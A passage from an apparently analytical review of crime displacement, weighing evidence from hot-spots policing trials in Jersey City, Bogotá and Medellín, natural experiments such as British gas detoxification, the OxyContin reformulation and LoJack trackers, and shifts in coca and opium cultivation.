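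Pooled estimates can still be uncertain, because a study planned around the target may record too few crimes nearby to detect displacement. With the least favourable results, the confidence interval for the pooled catchment ratio runs from 0.95 to 1.13. The lower bound would mean about 5% more crime nearby than expected, while the target ratio of 1.15 means about 13% less at the target. At that bound, the displacement share would be 40% if both areas began with the same amount of crime, and 100% if the catchment area began with two and a half times as much. The best estimate is still a slight improvement nearby. Sparse data reduce the number of studies that detect displacement, but they make a pooled average less certain without biasing it.

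The choice of control area is another source of error. In 11 of the 16 pooled studies, the evaluators compared the target and the catchment area with the same control area. If crime in the control area happens to rise by 10%, both ratios rise by 10%, and the project seems to work and to spread its benefits. Selecting the projects that worked will favour those where crime happened to rise in the control area, which may account for some of the 1.20 in the table. This bias also makes displacement look smaller than it is. In the few studies with a separate control for the catchment area, Bowers and colleagues found that using it reduced the improvement nearby, though the improvement remained significant. They also tested for unpublished failures, and their correction lowered the most favourable catchment ratio by about 0.05 and left the least favourable unchanged.

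Short follow-up probably also biases estimates of displacement downward, because offenders need time to adapt. Bowers, Johnson and Hirschfield (2004) studied a scheme that blocked access to the backs of houses. Burglars began to break in more often from the front, but not immediately, so a shorter study would have missed the switch. Burglary in the area still fell substantially. Many of the projects that Braga and colleagues collected lasted three months or less, and some evaluators stopped counting when the project ended. In Washington, DC, robbery calls from the target area fell during a summer crackdown but afterwards were higher than before the crackdown, although calls from the control area had fallen. Early measurements may also exaggerate diffusion, if it comes from deterrence that later fades.

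The catchment areas are mostly small. Many in the hot spots studies extend only one or two blocks, and in a trial at London bus stops it was a ring between 50 and 100 metres from each stop. Areas this small can miss both distant diffusion and distant displacement, and missing the displacement biases the displacement share downward. The main reply is that familiarity decay makes a lot of distant displacement unlikely when evaluators find little nearby. The results for larger areas fit this, but few evaluators have tested it by following offenders. Mazeika (2014) did so for the Washington crackdown and found little sign that a group of repeat offenders had moved elsewhere.

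The reviews also count offences without weighting them by harm, which hides malign displacement. In the West Midlands of England, extra patrols reduced street crime and calls about antisocial behaviour by 14% relative to comparison hot spots. But an index that weights offences by severity rose in the patrolled areas.

It is even harder to allow for switches to offences that victims rarely report, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing accepts that the reviews may undercount displacement because of them. The New Deal evaluation provides some contrary evidence, since crime seemed to switch from one type to another in at most 5% of the surrounding zones. But evaluators can detect such a switch only if somebody records the new offence. Unrecorded offences therefore also bias estimates of displacement downward, and more studies based on the same police records would not remove that bias.

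## Controlled trials of policing

*Does Crime Just Move Around the Corner?* (Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues, 2006), a controlled study in Jersey City, New Jersey, is one of the few evaluations of policing that focus mainly on displacement. Police concentrated on two sites, one known for street drug dealing and the other for prostitution, and gave no extra attention to two neighbouring catchment areas. Researchers made more than 6,000 timed observations of the sites and catchment areas, interviewed offenders and did street fieldwork.

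Direct observation suits these offences because neither party to a drug deal is likely to report it, so police records mostly show where officers have been making arrests. After a crackdown, the records may show more dealing at the target and none in the next street, whether or not dealing has moved there.

Drug dealing and prostitution fell at the target sites, and the catchment areas improved as well. Offenders gave practical reasons for not moving. A dealer would have to build up customers again, and people who already worked the new spot might be hostile. Some changed their methods instead, for example by arranging to meet clients in advance rather than waiting on the street.

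An observer on the street can't recognise a prearranged meeting, so part of the measured fall may reflect business that moved out of sight. Arrests may also have removed people who would otherwise have worked nearby, and two sites are too few to show how often such a result occurs. But the interviews show, as crime counts cannot, that these offenders had a lasting need for money and still thought moving wasn't worth it.

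### Bogotá

In 2016 the city of Bogotá ran a far larger trial (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021, *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*). It randomly assigned 1,919 street segments, each the stretch of street between two intersections, to eight months of doubled patrols, better city services, both or neither. The city acted on the consensus that such projects reduce crime and also benefit nearby streets, and the trial tested both beliefs. An earlier working paper (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2017, revised September 2018) gives the design and results in detail.

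Police patrolled 756 of the segments for 77 minutes a day more than the 92 minutes that comparison segments each received. The city sent contractors to 201 segments to repair street lights and clear rubbish, and 75 of these also received the extra patrols. The city hired no new officers, so the extra patrol time came from other segments. But at most two of the roughly 130 segments in each patrol area received extra patrols, so the others lost only about a minute a day each. Arrests did not rise, so jailing offenders probably did not affect the results.

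The police supplied crime records for all 136,984 street segments in the city, so Blattman and colleagues could look for displacement well beyond the usual one or two blocks. They compared segments within 250 metres of a treated one, segments 250 to 500 metres away, and segments further away. Reported crime did not differ significantly between the two outer groups, so the researchers combined those groups as the control.

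This comparison can overstate displacement because many high-crime streets in the dense city centre lie close to a treated street in almost any random draw, while quiet streets on the outskirts seldom do. Crime would therefore be higher near treated streets even if the patrols had no effect. Blattman and colleagues simulated the random assignment 1,000 times to find how often each street would fall into each group. They gave more weight to streets that had landed in an unlikely group, and compared the real result with the range of results that chance alone produced. Without these corrections, displacement would have looked much larger and highly statistically significant.

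The table gives their estimates of the change in reported crimes over the eight months. The model in the first column adds up the effects of patrols and services, and the model in the second also allows for a separate effect from combining them.

| Change in reported crimes | Separate effects | Combination allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Treated streets | −102 | +1 |
| Streets within 250 metres | +928 | +1,007 |
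| Whole city | +827 | +1,008 |
| 95% interval, whole city | −745 to +2,050 | −739 to +2,584 |
| Property crime, whole city | +990 | +1,384 |
| 95% interval, property crime | −438 to +1,813 | −122 to +2,681 |
| Violent crime, whole city | −177 | −369 |
| 95% interval, violent crime | −874 to +378 | −1,086 to +287 |

The figures for property and violent crime come from a separate calculation and do not add up exactly to the citywide total.

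On average, patrols reduced reported crime on a treated segment by 13% and services reduced it by 18%, but neither effect was statistically significant. Crime fell by a statistically significant 57% on the 75 segments that received both, but these were too few to change the city's total much. The best estimate is that citywide crime rose by 2% to 3%, though the interval includes no change and a small fall.

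In the journal version, Blattman and colleagues conclude that the two interventions did not reduce total crime by more than 2%. In the 2018 revision, they put the limit at 1% to 2%. They also wrote in that revision's abstract that a more intense state presence deters more crime, whereas in the journal abstract they report no meaningful or statistically significant reduction. In both versions, they report that property crime appeared to move nearby. According to *Unconditional Randomization Tests for Interference* (2024), the journal version's evidence for this was marginally significant, and there was no significant displacement of violent crime. The 2024 paper also questions the test behind both results, because the simulated draws assume that the patrols changed nothing anywhere. A test for displacement has to detect changes in nearby crime while allowing for a change at the target.

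The Bogotá estimates don't fit well with the idea that all the blocked crime moved elsewhere. In the first column, nine crimes appeared nearby for every one that the interventions blocked. A thief driven from a rich street to a poor one might need to steal more often to earn the same amount, but hardly nine times as often. In the second column, the interventions blocked no crime overall, so there was none to displace, and under Bowers and Johnson's rule no displacement share should be calculated. The increase nearby may be partly or wholly due to chance.

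### Medellín

A similar trial had taken place in Medellín a year earlier. Daniela Collazos and colleagues (2021) identified 967 hot spots among the city's 37,055 street segments, and for six months police increased daily patrol time on a random 384 of them from about an hour to at least 105 minutes. The researchers found no statistically significant effect on crime in the treated streets, within 125 metres of them, or between 125 and 250 metres away.

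In *Outcome Modeling in Design-Based Inference for Spatial Settings*, Sadeghpour and Hartman (2026) used the same data to look for effects up to a kilometre from each hot spot. They drew circles around every hot spot at 50-metre intervals, estimated the crime on each circle, and compared the circles around treated hot spots with those around untreated ones. They weighted each offence by its average prison sentence, so a homicide counts almost five times as much as a robbery. This measure is better than a plain count for detecting whether worse crimes replaced milder ones. The estimated effect was small and statistically insignificant at every distance.

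Sadeghpour and Hartman conclude that the patrols are unlikely to have displaced much crime within a kilometre, though they cannot exclude a small amount. Their method is weakest at short range, where familiarity decay predicts the most displacement. Only 12 to 14 street segments lie within 100 metres of a typical hot spot, and few are exactly at a given distance from it, so they had to estimate crime at that distance from surrounding streets. *A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Randomization Tests of Causal Effects Under General Interference* (2019) had tested the Medellín data differently. Sadeghpour and Hartman report that this line of work found signs of an effect between 225 and 425 metres from the hot spots, but the results were no longer statistically significant after adjustment for known differences between streets.

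The result is weaker evidence against displacement than it sounds, because the patrols had no detectable effect on crime at the hot spots. Blattman and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the Medellín trial, describe its early results as similar to Bogotá's. They cite small direct effects, no sign of benefits nearby, and confidence intervals too wide to rule out some displacement.

### What a small trial can miss

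Medellín and Bogotá are unusual in size. The median study of hot spots policing has fewer than 30 places in each arm, and Blattman and colleagues use a standard formula to show how little a study of that size can detect. For an 80% chance of finding an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect must be at least

2.8 × 2 × √((1 − R²) ÷ n)

standard deviations, where n is the number of places and R² is the share of the variation in crime that earlier crime and other known features explain. A standard deviation here measures how much crime varies from place to place.

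With 60 places, the smallest detectable effect is 0.72 standard deviations if known features explain none of the variation in crime (R² = 0), and 0.51 if they explain half. The average direct effect of hot spots policing across earlier studies is only 0.17. If all the blocked crime moved to catchment areas where crime varied as much as it did at the targets, it would raise crime there by 0.17 standard deviations, and a 60-place study would probably report no significant displacement. Detecting that rise reliably would take about 1,085 places with R² at zero. The study would need to be larger still if the catchment areas had more crime, and more variation in crime, than the targets.

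Blattman and colleagues accept that the pooled evidence leans towards diffusion of benefits, but question its precision. In a 2014 version of the review by Braga and colleagues, 8 of the 13 estimates of nearby effects had p-values below 0.001, although the median study among those 8 had fewer than 30 target places. The Bogotá trial had nearly 2,000 target places and never produced estimates that precise. Some of the early evaluators probably treated neighbouring streets as independent when they were not, which makes a result look more certain than it is. The pooled average may therefore be right, but its confidence interval is probably too narrow.

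Bogotá poses a different problem because the affected area is far larger than the treated one, so even a small rise in crime on each nearby segment can outweigh the crimes prevented. In the model with separate effects, patrols prevented 0.099 crimes on each of 756 segments, or about 75 in all. The estimated rise on each nearby segment was 0.017 crimes, or about one extra crime for every 59 segments in eight months. Across 52,095 nearby segments, that is 886 crimes. One extra crime for every 695 segments would have cancelled what the patrols prevented.

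Even the Bogotá trial could not reliably detect so small a rise. Its designers expected to detect nearby effects of about 0.02 standard deviations. On ordinary streets, one standard deviation was about 0.73 reported crimes over the eight months, so an effect of that size across 52,095 street segments is about 760 crimes. By this rough conversion, the patrols would have had to displace ten times as much crime as they blocked for the trial to detect it reliably. The trial therefore cannot distinguish a displacement share of 20% from one of 100%.

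The Bogotá trial is much more informative about large benefits nearby. In the 2014 review, the average improvement near patrolled hot spots was 0.104 standard deviations. An improvement of that size on every nearby segment in Bogotá would have meant almost 4,000 fewer reported crimes, which is far outside the trial's interval. But the reviewed studies mostly measured effects within one or two blocks, where any benefit should be greatest. Also, the 90% interval for Bogotá just includes the review's average when crime is measured with a broader index that includes a survey of residents.

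### Lasting motives and passing ones

Blattman and colleagues suggested in the 2018 revision that motive explains why property crime seemed to move and violent crime did not. A thief who sees a patrol still wants money and can look for it on another street, but a drunk who would have started a fight outside a bar may have no reason to start one later somewhere else. The city estimated that fights led to 81% of its homicides in 2015. The abstract of the journal version no longer includes this explanation based on motive.

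The best evidence for it is the difference between the two kinds of crime. In the model that allows for combined patrols and services, property crime rose by 1,753 relative to violent crime, with a p-value below 0.01. In the simpler model the gap was 1,167, with a p-value of 0.06. Neither p-value is adjusted for the number of comparisons in the study. Blattman and colleagues modelled how the effect of patrols changes with distance in four ways, and two of them showed a rise in nearby property crime significant at the 10% level. *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (2025) reports that violent crime in targeted hot spots in Dallas fell by 11% during the first year with no sign of spatial displacement, though that was not a randomised trial.

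The size of the changes is harder to reconcile with the motive explanation. Subtracting violent crime from the totals in the simpler model leaves about 42 property crimes prevented on treated streets and about 1,045 extra ones nearby. In the other model, property crime on treated streets rose slightly. If thieves had moved because of the patrols, property crime on treated streets should have fallen by much more than either model estimates.

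Of the estimated 369 violent crimes prevented, 332 were on streets near the patrolled ones. That is hard to explain if patrols merely interrupted fights that had no reason to resume, because violence should then have fallen only on the patrolled streets. Officers travelling to and from their assigned segments may have broken up fights on the way, but the fall in violence may also be chance.

The division between property and violent crime also does not match the division between lasting and passing motives. The study reasonably counts violent robbery as a property crime, but a contract killing is a violent crime with a lasting motive, and some thefts are as impulsive as any fight. In a separate randomised trial in Bogotá, which Blattman and colleagues cite, posters gave the number of arrests at particular places. Reports of economically motivated crimes fell there, but reports of crimes of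 passion did not. This supports the idea that thieves respond to risk, and makes it less likely that the threat of a patrol alone prevents brawls.

Results from other places also suggest that motive alone does not explain whether crime moves. In Jersey City, people who sold drugs or sex for a living mostly did not move. Blattman and colleagues describe early results from Medellín in which car thefts fell both on the patrolled streets and near them, although car thieves presumably have as lasting a motive as other thieves. In a trial of drunk-driving checkpoints in India, drivers took other routes. Their motive lasted only until they got home, but another road was available and easy to take.

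An offender will probably move only if his motive survives the intervention, but moving also depends on having somewhere suitable to go. The dealers in Jersey City would have had to find new customers on somebody else's corner, whereas a pickpocket may need only another busy street. Blattman and colleagues propose treating whole clusters of neighbouring hot spots at once, so that the nearest alternatives are covered too. If nearby substitutes make displacement easy, property crime should move less in such a trial than it appeared to in Bogotá.

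## Natural experiments in which one method was removed

A patrol makes a street riskier for a few months, after which thieves can return. By changing a product, a company can remove a way of doing harm permanently and for almost everyone at once. Researchers call this a natural experiment. Nobody assigned the removal at random, but the people affected did not choose it, so a sudden change in their behaviour is probably a response to it.

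Ideally, a method is removed for reasons unrelated to the people who used it. The British switch to non-toxic gas came closest to this, because suppliers made it for commercial reasons. But Purdue Pharma redesigned its painkiller OxyContin because people misused it, and airports installed metal detectors because of hijackings. To study the effects of such responses, researchers have to rely on the exact date of the change, or on differences in how strongly it affected different places.

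### Household gas in Britain

Between 1963 and 1975, the annual number of suicides in England and Wales fell 35%, from 5,714 to 3,693, while suicide rose in most other European countries. Over the same period, non-toxic gas gradually replaced the toxic gas piped into homes. Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, attribute the fall to this change. Domestic gas accounted for 40% of suicides in 1963, or about 2,290 deaths, and almost none in 1975.

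Gas suicides fell by about 2,290 and the total fell by 2,021, so suicides by other methods rose by about 270. If they would otherwise have stayed level, the displacement share was roughly 12%. A share of 100% would mean that suicides by other methods would otherwise have fallen by almost 60%, which is hard to believe when suicide was rising in most of Europe.

Some groups may have had more displacement than the total shows. In *The coal gas story*, Kreitman (1976) found that gas suicides declined in every age and sex group in England and Wales and in Scotland, in step with the change in the gas. But suicides by other methods generally increased, markedly so in some groups.

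Unemployment may explain part of that increase. Kreitman and Platt, in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, report a correlation of 0.88 between unemployment and suicide by other methods from 1955 to 1980. Two series that both rise over 25 years will correlate strongly even if neither affects the other, so this is weak evidence by itself. But it suggests that suicide by other methods might have increased without the change in the gas, in which case the 12% is too high.

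Scotland and the Netherlands are harder cases, because the change in the gas seemed to reduce suicide less there. Clarke and Mayhew, in *Crime as Opportunity*, concluded that a coincidental rise in suicide by other methods had hidden the benefit. They may be right, but a defender of the hydraulic view could call the same rise displacement. The English figures are more convincing because suicide overall fell so far.

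The case interested criminologists because it suggests that opportunity can determine whether an act happens, as well as how. The figures count deaths, so a death by another method is as serious as the one it replaced, and the displacement was not malign (it did not lead to more serious harm).

### OxyContin and heroin

OxyContin is a prescription opioid that releases its dose over twelve hours. Crushing the original pill released the whole dose at once, which made the pill attractive to misuse and easy to overdose on. In August 2010, Purdue replaced it in the United States with a version that was much harder to crush or dissolve. No other company could legally supply the old pill, and the price hardly changed. The case therefore isolates how users responded from how rival producers responded, which is hard to do in most drug markets.

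Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been before the change. The rate ranged from 0.26% of people aged 12 and over in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. Self-reported misuse fell by about 40% nationally between 2010 and 2014, and it fell most in the states where it had been most common.

Heroin deaths followed nearly the same path in high-misuse and low-misuse states until 2010, then diverged. For each extra percentage point of earlier OxyContin misuse, a state had about 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people in 2013. Earlier misuse of painkillers in general did not predict such an increase, so broader policies against opioid misuse are unlikely to explain the divergence.

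Alpert and colleagues calculate that the new pill caused as much as 80% of the national growth in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. This figure is less secure than the comparison between states because they had to estimate what would have happened in a state with no OxyContin misuse, and no such state exists. The calculation also puts the growth at 101%, but their introduction describes a three-fold increase. If deaths rose from 1 to 3 per 100,000, the 1.1 per 100,000 that they attribute to the new pill would be only a little over half of the increase.

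The timing is strong evidence that the new pill had an effect. In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) used a statistical method to find the date when a trend most clearly changed. For heroin deaths, that date was September 2010, one month after the switch. Shipments of oxycodone, OxyContin's active ingredient, stopped rising in the same quarter, while shipments of seven other opioids showed no significant downward break.

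Florida was also closing clinics that sold opioids freely, including to visitors from other states, but most of these measures took effect in the second half of 2011 or later. Evans and colleagues estimate that the measures explain at most a quarter of the increase in heroin deaths in the states whose residents had used the clinics.

Neither team found that the new pill reduced overdose deaths overall. Evans and colleagues write in their abstract that a heroin death replaced each prevented opioid death, but their test shows only that the data cannot rule out one-for-one replacement. Alpert and colleagues' estimates for total overdose deaths are slightly positive but also imprecise. The displacement share, counted in deaths, was therefore probably close to 100% in the first few years, though it could have been well above or below that.

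The share also varied from state to state. Evans and colleagues grouped the states by how much oxycodone they had received before the change and by how many heroin deaths they had recorded, which they took as a sign of how easy heroin was to buy. In states where both had been high, combined deaths from heroin and other opioids kept growing at least as fast as before. In states where oxycodone use had been high but heroin scarce, the growth slowed. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant.

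The displacement was malign, because a fairly small number of people moved to a much deadlier drug. Alpert and colleagues cite a survey of people in treatment who had used OxyContin. A third said they had replaced it with other drugs, and 70% of that third, or about 23% of everyone surveyed, had switched to heroin.

Evans and colleagues put the yearly risk of a fatal overdose at about 0.15% for people who use painkillers recreationally and 0.5% for people who use heroin. On those figures heroin is 3.3 times as deadly, so if 30% of the people blocked from misusing OxyContin switched to heroin, the added deaths would cancel out the lives saved. At 23%, the added deaths would cancel out about 77% of the lives saved. That share could be higher, since newcomers to heroin don't know how strong it is. Evans and colleagues think the number of people misusing either kind of drug probably fell, so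 a count of users would have made the new pill look like a success.

A later study, *Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation* (Graham, de New and colleagues, 2023), examined Opana ER, a rival prescription opioid that users could still crush. Use of Opana ER roughly doubled in the 18 months after OxyContin's reformulation. By January 2012 the increase equaled about 41% of the fall in OxyContin use, though these figures come from shipments and include ordinary medical use. The drug's maker then introduced a crush-resistant version too, and heroin deaths rose further in states where Opana ER had been popular. A study that ended in January 2012 would have missed this second displacement.

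Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, extended the comparison between states to 2017. By then, a state with one standard deviation more OxyContin misuse before the reformulation had 4.7 more overdose deaths of all kinds per 100,000 people than it would otherwise have had. Most of the increase involved synthetic opioids, mainly illegally made fentanyl, which suppliers mixed into heroin. Cocaine deaths rose too, mainly those that also involved synthetic opioids.

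Powell and Pacula argue that former OxyContin users enlarged the illegal market, which encouraged suppliers to turn to fentanyl. If so, the displacement share rose above 100%, and some of the harm fell on cocaine users who may never have taken OxyContin. Powell and Pacula also found no sign that fewer people were becoming dependent, the main long-term benefit a safer pill might bring. First-time admissions for heroin treatment increased in the more exposed states.

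They randomly reassigned the states' misuse rates 999 times and found that the link to total deaths was unlikely to be due to chance. Other differences between the states could still explain the link, and this becomes more of a concern the longer the study runs. There is strong evidence that people moved to heroin soon after August 2010, but it is much less certain, though plausible, that the new pill also helped cause the fentanyl epidemic.

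### Metal detectors and other hostage-taking

In January 1973, American airports began screening all passengers, and airports in other countries also adopted metal detectors. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler studied the effects in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), using quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. They modelled several kinds of attack together, allowing a change in one to affect the others, and estimated how the number of each changed when a new security measure began.

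Hijackings fell sharply after airports introduced metal detectors, but other kinds of hostage-taking increased. This is consistent with groups seeking publicity, ransom or the release of prisoners, which they could also pursue by taking hostages elsewhere. The evidence is weaker than for OxyContin because there was no comparable set of places without detectors, and counts of attacks don't show whether the same groups switched. The United States and Cuba also signed an agreement against hijacking in February 1973, which makes it harder to tell how much of the fall was due to the detectors.

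A ratio of incidents would be a poor measure of the displacement share here, because hijacking an airliner with a hundred people aboard and kidnapping one person each count as one incident. For the same reason, the rise in other hostage-taking does not by itself show malign displacement. A more worrying result in the paper is that after the United States fortified its embassies, attacks on them fell but assassinations increased. If attackers switched from damaging guarded buildings to killing people outside them, that displacement was malign.

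### Hidden and known car trackers

LoJack is a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find a stolen car. In the United States, nothing on the outside of a car showed that it had one. In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998), Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt compared cities as LoJack became available in different years. Car theft fell sharply in cities where it was introduced, while other kinds of crime hardly changed. They found no sign of displacement, and most of the benefit went to car owners who had not bought the device.

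Suppose one car in ten has a tracker, and a thief who takes such a car has a 50% chance of being caught. If he can't tell which cars have trackers, every theft carries a 5% risk, and over 20 thefts his chance of being caught at least once is 64%. He may steal fewer cars or stop altogether. If the trackers are visible, he can take only cars without them, at no added risk, and the owners of those cars may be worse off than before trackers were introduced.

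Ford fitted certain new models with LoJack trackers as standard in some Mexican states. The trackers were hidden, but a thief could infer from the model and the state that a car had one. Marco Gonzalez-Navarro found in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (2013) that thefts of the protected cars fell by about half, but thefts of the same models increased in states where Ford sold them without the tracker.

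This displacement was not obviously malign, since one car theft replaced another. But it moved the loss to owners elsewhere, whereas the hidden trackers in American cities had protected other owners. A hidden tracker may help a buyer recover his car, but it does little to stop a thief from choosing that car, so the buyer has less reason to pay for the tracker than its public benefit would justify.

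### Motive, substitutes and visibility

| Change | Motive | Nearest substitute | Could people tell what was protected? | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic gas, England and Wales | Often temporary | Other methods | Yes, but the change covered every home | About 12% on a simple count |
| New OxyContin pill | Dependence | Opana ER, then heroin | Yes | Near 100% of deaths at first, and malign |
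| Airport metal detectors | Planned political or financial aims | Hostage-taking elsewhere | Yes | Some, with no reliable share |
| LoJack, United States | Mostly money | Other cars | No | None found; benefits spread |
| LoJack, Mexico | Mostly money | The same models in other states | Yes, from the model and state | Some, to other states |

The gas and OxyContin cases differ as the distinction between impulsive and sustained motives would predict. A suicidal crisis may pass, while someone dependent on opioids still needs them the next day. But the cases differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot show how much motive matters. The available substitutes may explain part of the difference. Other methods of suicide remained available throughout, but Clarke and Mayhew stress that a person must also find a method acceptable. Heroin has nearly the same effect on the body as OxyContin.

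Comparisons within a single case are more informative. Before August 2010, people in many states misused OxyContin for presumably similar reasons, but only some lived where heroin was easy to buy. The different trends in deaths are good evidence that substitutes matter even when motives are much the same. The two LoJack studies cover the same device and the same crime, so comparing them suggests that hiding protection can turn displacement into diffusion. That inference is weaker because car theft and policing differ between Mexico and the United States in ways that neither study measured.

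Visibility matters most when an offender can choose between protected and unprotected targets. It made little difference with gas or OxyContin, because the change reached almost every home or every new prescription and left no unprotected version to look for.

These cases cannot show how often removing a method causes displacement, because this section includes them for their differing results, and researchers know them well partly because those results are striking. An average of their displacement shares would be meaningless, and a different selection of cases could make either extreme look normal. With only five results and three features to explain them (motive, substitutes and visibility), it is easy to find a pattern after the fact. A fairer test would list products that companies or governments had withdrawn and use these features to predict the displacement for each before checking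 what people did next.

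## Drug supply enforcement: cultivation records and trafficking data

Unlike OxyContin, cocaine and heroin have no single maker. If a government destroys a crop or seizes a shipment, other growers and traffickers can supply the same drug.

### Coca in the 1990s

Coca, the bush whose leaves contain cocaine, helped make the balloon effect well known. Peru had more than half of the world's coca in 1995, but by 2000 Colombia had almost three quarters. The table shows the area under coca in thousands of hectares. The figures come from the historical series of the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), except those for 2024, which come from reports of the latest surveys in Alzate's *Colombia tiene más cultivos de hoja de coca que de cebolla*, The Brussels Times' *Peru* and Diario Libre's *Los cultivos de hoja de coca en Bolivia se incrementaron* (2026).

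| Country | 1995 | 2000 | 2013 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | 115 | 43 | 50 | 90 |
| Bolivia | 49 | 15 | 23 | 34 |
| Colombia | 51 | 163 | 48 | 261 |
| Total | 215 | 221 | 121 | 385 |

Between 1995 and 2000, Peru and Bolivia lost 106,000 hectares of coca and Colombia gained 112,000, so the total area across the three countries hardly changed. Simply dividing the gain by the loss gives a displacement share of 106%.

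The usual explanation for the shift of coca growing from Peru to Colombia is a campaign against traffickers' aircraft. In the early 1990s traffickers flew half-processed coca from Peru to laboratories in Colombia. From 1995 the Peruvian air force, using American intelligence, forced or shot down suspect planes. Buyers stopped coming, the price of leaf in Peru collapsed and many farmers abandoned their fields. Refiners in Colombia then wanted leaf from closer by, and Colombian farmers planted coca to supply them.

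But in the same years, a fungus was killing coca bushes in the Upper Huallaga valley, then Peru's main growing region. In Colombia, fighting drove rural families into remote areas with no roads for taking legal crops to market, and guerrillas protected and taxed coca growers. Colombian coca might have spread for these reasons anyway, in which case it took customers from Peruvian farmers rather than replacing leaf that the campaign had blocked. Bolivia fits the usual explanation badly because its main eradication drive began in 1998, when Colombia's coca area had already doubled and Bolivia's had fallen only to 38,000 hectares.

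The figures are also less reliable than they look. The American government was the only source on Bolivia's coca area before UN monitoring began, as TNI, a research institute in Amsterdam, points out. It also supplied the early Colombian figures. UNODC has supported surveys in Colombia since 1999, but they did not cover the whole country until 2001. In the historical series, Colombia's coca area jumps from 102,000 hectares in 1998 to 160,000 in 1999, the year the source changes. Using the American estimate for 2000, about 136,000 hectares, would reduce the 106% to 80%.

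### Coca since 2000

The same calculation gives a very different result for the next period. Between 2000 and 2013, Colombia sprayed and uprooted coca on a large scale, and its coca area fell by 115,000 hectares. Peru and Bolivia together gained about 15,000, or 13% of the Colombian loss. If the first ratio is taken as proof of a balloon effect, the second has to count as evidence against one. Neither ratio measures the share of cultivation that enforcement displaced, because both assume that the areas would have stayed the same without it.

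Coca cultivation has expanded in all three countries since 2013, so movement between them cannot explain the increase. In Colombia the area rose almost fourfold by 2017, to 171,000 hectares. *Good Incentives, Bad Timing* (Mejia, Prem and Vargas, 2019) links this rise to a programme to pay farmers who replaced their coca with legal crops. The government announced the payments before it was ready to make them, which gave farmers a reason to plant coca to qualify. The programme could therefore backfire without displacing coca from anywhere else.

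Coca has also moved little within Colombia in recent years. Indepaz (2026), a Colombian peace research institute, reports from UNODC's survey for 2024 that 90% of the crop was in territories that had grown it for ten years. Three departments gained 19,000 hectares and three others lost 9,000, so relocation from the departments that lost coca could explain less than half of the gain.

Peru is the exception to the general growth. ABC Color's *Perú reduce en un 5,8 % sus cultivos de coca en 2025* (2026) reports that the country's coca area fell from 95,008 hectares in 2022 to 84,546 in 2025, according to the government's survey with UNODC. In 2024 the authorities destroyed 26,475 hectares of coca, but the total fell by only 3,029. The Brussels Times attributes the difference to replanting in other, often more remote, places.

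If no farmer abandoned a field, new planting came to about 23,400 hectares, or 89% of the area destroyed. This would be the displacement share only if farmers would have planted nothing new without eradication. If they would have planted 10,000 hectares anyway, the share was about 51%. The head of Peru's drug agency has also warned that illegal mining now occupies some land where coca used to grow. If eradication drove people into mining, a coca survey would count the reduction in coca but miss the harm from mining that replaced it.

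The area under coca is an imperfect measure of cocaine production. In Colombia, that area rose by 10% in 2023, but potential cocaine production rose by 53%, according to UNODC's *Monitoring of Territories with Presence of Coca Crops*. A government could therefore reduce the area under coca and still see cocaine exports rise.

### Opium after the Taliban ban

The Taliban's April 2022 ban on opium poppy tests the balloon effect better than most coca campaigns because it was sudden and large. Afghanistan had about 233,000 hectares of poppy in 2022, when the Taliban still let farmers harvest their crop, and about 10,000 in 2025. The world total in 2025 was 113,800 hectares, 63% less than in 2022, according to UNODC's *Illicit crop cultivation*. That implies the total fell by about 194,000 hectares, from about 308,000. Afghanistan's area fell by 223,000 hectares, so cultivation elsewhere must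 have grown by about 29,000, or 13% of the Afghan loss.

Myanmar accounts for nearly half of that increase. UN surveys put its poppy area at about 40,000 hectares in 2022 and 53,000 in 2025. However, the area had already grown by about a third in the season before the ban, after the military coup of 2021 damaged the rest of the economy, so part of the later growth would probably have happened even without the ban. The 13% figure may also be too low for the long run. ABC Color's *Afganistán multiplica por cinco la producción de opio pese al veto* (2026), citing UNODC's October 2026 survey of Afghanistan, reports that traffickers kept supplying opiates from stocks built up before the ban. While those stocks lasted, growers in other countries had less lost supply to replace.

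Poppy has since begun to return within Afghanistan. The same survey found 43,300 hectares in 2026, and output rose from 300 to 1,500 tonnes. The south-west used to be the main growing area, but the north-east now has 80% of the crop. Khaama Press' *Afghanistan Opium Production Rises Fivefold in 2026* (2026) gives the share as three quarters. The north-east leads mostly because cultivation in the south-west collapsed, although the change looks like a balloon effect on a map. Even if all the north-eastern cultivation had moved from elsewhere, it would equal only about 15% of the national area in 2022.

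Higher prices help to explain the return of poppy cultivation. A kilogram of dry opium sold for less than 100 dollars before the ban and about 500 in 2026. UNODC values the 2026 crop at 525 million dollars at the first stage of trade. The 2021 crop was over four times as large but, at pre-ban prices, was worth at most 680 million. Traders collect most of this money, but Bjelica (2026), in *Afghan Opium Poppy Cultivation on the Rise*, reports that farmers cite debt, failed crops and a lack of alternatives as reasons to take the risk.

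Some farmers now also hide small plots among cereals, plant inside walled compounds and stagger their sowing and harvests. UNODC relies on satellite images because it cannot survey systematically on the ground, so it may miss some of these plots. The Taliban, however, say the true area is almost half of UNODC's figure because they eradicated about 22,000 hectares. UNODC replies that it has already allowed for eradication and could not verify the Taliban's eradication total.

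### Spraying near the Ecuadorian border

Governments spray where coca is spreading, so a simple comparison can make spraying appear to increase coca growing. One earlier study tried to correct for this by using the distance from sprayed land to the nearest military base, and still found more coca where there was more spraying. Rozo's *On the Unintended Consequences of Enforcement on Illegal Drug Producing Countries* (2024) objects that the location of the bases probably depended on coca too.

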